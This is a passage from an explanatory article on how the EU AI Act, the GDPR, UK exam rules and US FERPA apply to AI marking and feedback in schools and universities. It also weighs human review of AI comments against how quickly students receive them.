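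Under the Commission's draft, AI "evaluates learning outcomes" only if it contributes to a summative assessment, so feedback and support during a course are not covered. The Act's wording is broader. The Annex III entry, as reproduced by Limante (2026) in *AI in Education*, covers evaluating learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer" students' learning. A program that tests a student on equations and then picks the next exercise seems to fit those words, yet the draft places such adaptive systems outside the high-risk class. A court could disagree with the Commission, so a supplier that relies on the draft takes some legal risk.

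### Three cases under the AI Act

Suppose Amira's school uses AI to comment on practice essays. Under the draft guidelines, this use isn't high-risk, whether or not a teacher reads the comments first. It could become high-risk if her teacher later used the AI's output to decide her final mark. The Commission's example is a learning assistant that supports students through the year but also produces reports that teachers use when setting grades. Splitting the software into a feedback module and a grading module wouldn't avoid the high-risk classification, because the Commission would assess them as one system if their joint output influences the grading decision.

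The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists as high-risk systems that propose grades for work that counts, even if a teacher always makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, so a provider can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems just by adding an approval step.

Article 6 of the Act has four exceptions, which cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, the detection of patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. Under the draft guidelines, a suggested mark does not count as preparatory, because a specific recommendation about one student plays too large a part in the outcome. A preparatory tool can give the teacher general information, such as the rules that apply.

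Other marking tools can use the exceptions:

- A program that averages marks teachers have already given performs a narrow procedural task.
- A program that looks for oddities in a teacher's past marking is exempt if a person properly reviews what it flags. It would probably lose the exemption if it also proposed new marks.
- A tool that polishes comments a teacher has already written seems to qualify as improving finished human work, as long as it leaves her judgment unchanged.

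Introducing a marking system in stages doesn't change its risk class. The EU AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, so one sold to set final marks is high-risk even while a university is only testing it alongside human markers and not using its marks. Providers of general assistants such as ChatGPT don't sell them mainly for marking. But under Article 25, a university that set one up to decide final marks could take on the provider's duties as well as its own, even if it had only written a prompt.

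A dropout risk score that prompts an adviser to phone a student is probably not high-risk. Predicting dropout isn't on the Annex III list, and the draft guidelines also leave out learning analytics that track students' engagement and give teachers insights. Such a score is profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 6 removes all four exceptions from systems that profile people, but only if Annex III already covers them.

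If the college used the same score to move the student to an easier course or keep her from advancing, it would be assigning her to a course or deciding her level of education. Annex III covers both, and no exception would apply because the scoring is profiling.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school can't use webcam images to guess which students are frustrated and need a hint.

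### What the AI Act means by oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected results, override its output and stop it. Oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each mark. It requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A university could therefore release some marks unread and still comply, if its staff could find faults and act on them. New Zealand's exam authority had no documented way to return to an earlier version of its model when consultants first reviewed it in 2025, and a European institution in that position would find it harder to comply.

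The article also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weak because a provider might be able to satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning, and the experts in the EduPanel study missed most of the planted errors despite a warning.

Article 26 sets the duties of institutions as deployers. A university using AI to suggest final marks would have to:

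- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and support them
- make sure that any data it feeds in is relevant and representative
- stop using the system and report it if it seems to pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
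- tell students that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

A teaching assistant who can't change a mark without the professor's permission lacks the authority that the second duty requires, and a teacher with hundreds of marks to approve in an evening arguably lacks the support. Six months is a short time for a university to keep logs. The log for an essay marked in October could be gone by April, well before a student appeals against her summer result. An institution should keep the logs for as long as students can appeal, if data protection law allows it.

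### When is an approval click a human decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it restricts unreviewed marking more tightly than the AI Act will. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

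A comment on a draft rarely has effects that serious, but a final mark that decides whether a student graduates almost certainly does. The 70% of scripts in New Zealand's writing test that no person re-marked would therefore raise an immediate Article 22 problem if the students were in the EU. Consent would be a doubtful solution, because a student who needs the qualification can't easily refuse. An exam authority would probably need a law that permits marking without human review, and a recital to the GDPR says such decisions should not concern a child.

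In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder for institutions to reply, as many would, that a person makes the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman had been unable to get credit after a lender received her score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. Had the court accepted this, nobody would have been properly answerable, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

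The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells suggested marks or dropout scores to universities. If staff nearly always follow them in decisions that matter, the company may be making automated decisions, even though a member of staff confirms each one. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear how it applies when a university runs the AI itself. A university that does so still faces the older question of whether the person who approves the mark really decides anything.

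In the final 2018 version of their guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities say that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers the relevant information.

A routine approval click therefore probably doesn't count as a human decision, but the approval rate alone can't show whether a click was routine. Suppose two lecturers each approve 97 of 100 suggested marks. One read every essay, while the other finished all 100 in 20 minutes, or 12 seconds each. Only the first has a good claim to have made the decisions. To prove it, the university would need to have recorded more than the clicks, such as how long each lecturer spent reviewing and what share of planted errors each one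 caught.

The UK has loosened its version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that allow significant automated decisions in more circumstances, though it keeps tight limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Institutions must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. A British university therefore has more room to acknowledge that a decision is automated and offer these safeguards. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so approving an automated result without properly considering it doesn't exempt the decision from the rules, just as it doesn't in the EU.

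### British exam rules are stricter than British data law

The rules on AI marking are stricter for qualifications such as GCSEs and A-levels, the main school exams in England. In *Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector*, published in April 2024, England's qualifications regulator said that an exam board that used AI as the sole marker would break its rules. Ofqual's concerns included bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of seeing how an AI arrived at a mark. Boards can still use AI in other ways, such as to check the quality of human marking.

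Schools mark some work themselves, including coursework, under rules from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) allows teachers to use AI when they mark, but not as the sole marker. The teacher must review all of the student's work, decide what mark it deserves regardless of any AI suggestion, and take responsibility for that mark.

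This is far more demanding than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A person must read every piece, which rules out selective automation, and can't approve a mark after only a quick look at the AI's reasons. It doesn't require blind marking, though, so seeing the AI's suggested mark could still sway a teacher who follows every rule.

Neither body's ban on using AI as the sole marker covers comments on practice essays. But the usual advice to start with drafts is risky for coursework, because JCQ limits how much help teachers can give on work that counts towards the grade. Teachers can generally offer broad advice, but detailed suggestions for improving a draft can count as assistance that the school has to record and take into account in the mark. An AI that returns ten specific corrections on a history coursework draft could therefore break this rule. A school should use such a tool on separate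 practice tasks, unless the rules for the qualification allow more. JCQ revises its documents regularly, so the school also needs to check the current year's edition.

### Student privacy law in the United States

American federal law regulates who receives students' work more than who marks it. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires schools and universities that receive federal education money to get consent before they disclose personal information from a student's education records. Consent comes from a parent, or from the student once she turns 18 or enters college.

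Schools can share records with an AI company without consent if they treat it as a "school official". The company must be doing a job the school's staff would otherwise do, the school must directly control how the company uses the records, and the company can't pass them on freely. A contract for a marking tool can meet these conditions. A teacher who pastes named essays into her personal chatbot account probably doesn't meet them, because the school can't control what the chatbot's owner does with the essays. Federal online privacy rules add limits for children under 13, and many states have their own student-privacy laws.

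FERPA also lets families inspect records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. They can use this right to fix a recording error, such as a teacher's mark of 84 entered as 48, but not to argue that the essay deserved 90. FERPA gives students no general right to have a person review an AI's mark, so they must rely on state rules, such as those behind the re-marking in Texas, or on a college's appeals policy.

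### What students have to be told

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for tools that only assist a person who gives the final response, so the rule may not cover AI feedback that a teacher reviews and finalises.

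Under Article 50, a student who chats with an AI tutor must be made aware that it is an AI. If her teacher edits and sends comments that an AI drafted, Article 50 probably doesn't require anyone to tell her. It is less clear whether she must be told when AI comments reach her automatically, because a one-way comment may not count as an interaction. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that computers can detect it, but a student reading her feedback wouldn't see the mark.

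From December 2027, the AI Act will require institutions to tell students when a high-risk system helps to decide their results. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and students' right to an explanation.

Elsewhere the institution has to set its own policy. The label "AI-assisted feedback" is too vague, because it could describe comments that a teacher rewrote or comments that nobody read. Students need to know which they have received, so the institution could tell them "AI drafted these comments and Ms Khan checked them against your essay" or "AI wrote these comments and no teacher has read them". If it uses the first notice, the teacher has to check the comments on every essay, even at the end of a long evening of marking.

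### Do students trust feedback labelled as AI?

Students trust AI feedback less than a teacher's. Henderson, Bearman and colleagues surveyed almost 7,000 students at four Australian universities for *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback* (2025). About half had used AI to get feedback. Similar shares of students found AI and teacher feedback helpful, but about nine in ten considered teachers' feedback trustworthy, compared with about six in ten for AI's. Most of this AI feedback presumably came from chatbots that students consulted themselves, so a tool their university had tested might do better.

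*AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 457 students, separated the effect of knowing who wrote feedback from the quality of the comments, which a survey can't do. The students rated the same feedback before and after learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Once they knew, they rated the AI's feedback lower and favoured the human feedback more.

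The October 2026 experiment showed that lower ratings don't have to mean worse revisions. Some distrust may even help if it makes students check comments before following them. But it would also lead some students to ignore correct comments, and weak students may not know how to check a comment.

Hiding the source of feedback to keep ratings up would do more harm than good, because students who later discovered that no teacher had read their essays would have reason to doubt all their feedback, including comments their teachers did write.

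### How students can challenge it

Students in the EU can ask to see the personal data an institution holds about them. In a 2017 case brought by a trainee accountant named Nowak, the Court of Justice ruled that this data includes a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. AI comments on a student's work would presumably count too. The right to correct personal data doesn't let candidates change wrong answers after the exam, but they can complain if, for example, someone mixed up two scripts.

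Formal appeals are designed for marks. In England and Wales, the independent body that reviews students' complaints about universities can't overrule academic judgment, which normally includes deciding what mark an essay deserves. A university probably couldn't use that protection for a mark that no academic had judged, so automating marking may expose it to challenges it could previously dismiss.

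A false AI comment on a draft doesn't change the student's result, so she may have nothing to appeal. She mainly needs an answer before she hands in the revision. A button beside each comment could let her select the passage the AI misread and send it to a teacher along with the comment, but this won't help if the reply comes after the revision is due. If she disputes a mark, the teacher who reviews it should mark the work blind.

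### Should a person always read the feedback?

Defenders of permanent human review have reasons besides catching errors. A teacher who comments on an essay can explain her reasoning, change her mind and remember the student's difficulty next week. This may partly explain why students trust teachers more than AI. Reviewers also improve comments that were already correct, as the Michigan assistants did. And a school that stops reviewing AI feedback on drafts may find it easier to stop reviewing AI marks later.

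However, checking the AI's comments makes students wait. Suppose 120 students hand in drafts and each draft takes five minutes to check, for a total of ten hours. A teacher who can spare two hours a week finishes after five weeks, by which time most students have moved on. If 2% of the drafts would get a seriously false comment and she catches half of them, her checking protects about one student and delays feedback for nearly everyone.

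If the AI's error rate were as high as 20%, she would protect 12 students by reviewing the comments, and releasing them unread would be hard to defend. The argument for speed therefore depends on the school having measured the AI's error rate. It also assumes that students would otherwise get feedback late or not at all. Unreviewed AI feedback has much less to offer where a teacher already comments on every draft within a few days.

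If a school refuses to release unreviewed AI comments, students can still get them elsewhere. Half of the Australian students were already getting feedback from AI, and many were probably using general chatbots without their teacher's rubric. A school-tested tool with a clear label and a quick way to reach a teacher could be safer than what they would otherwise use.

The case for giving fast feedback on drafts seems stronger to the extent that the comments are accurate and students can question them in time. It doesn't apply to final marks, because a student who can't revise her work gains little from getting the result the same night, and a wrong mark may follow her for years.
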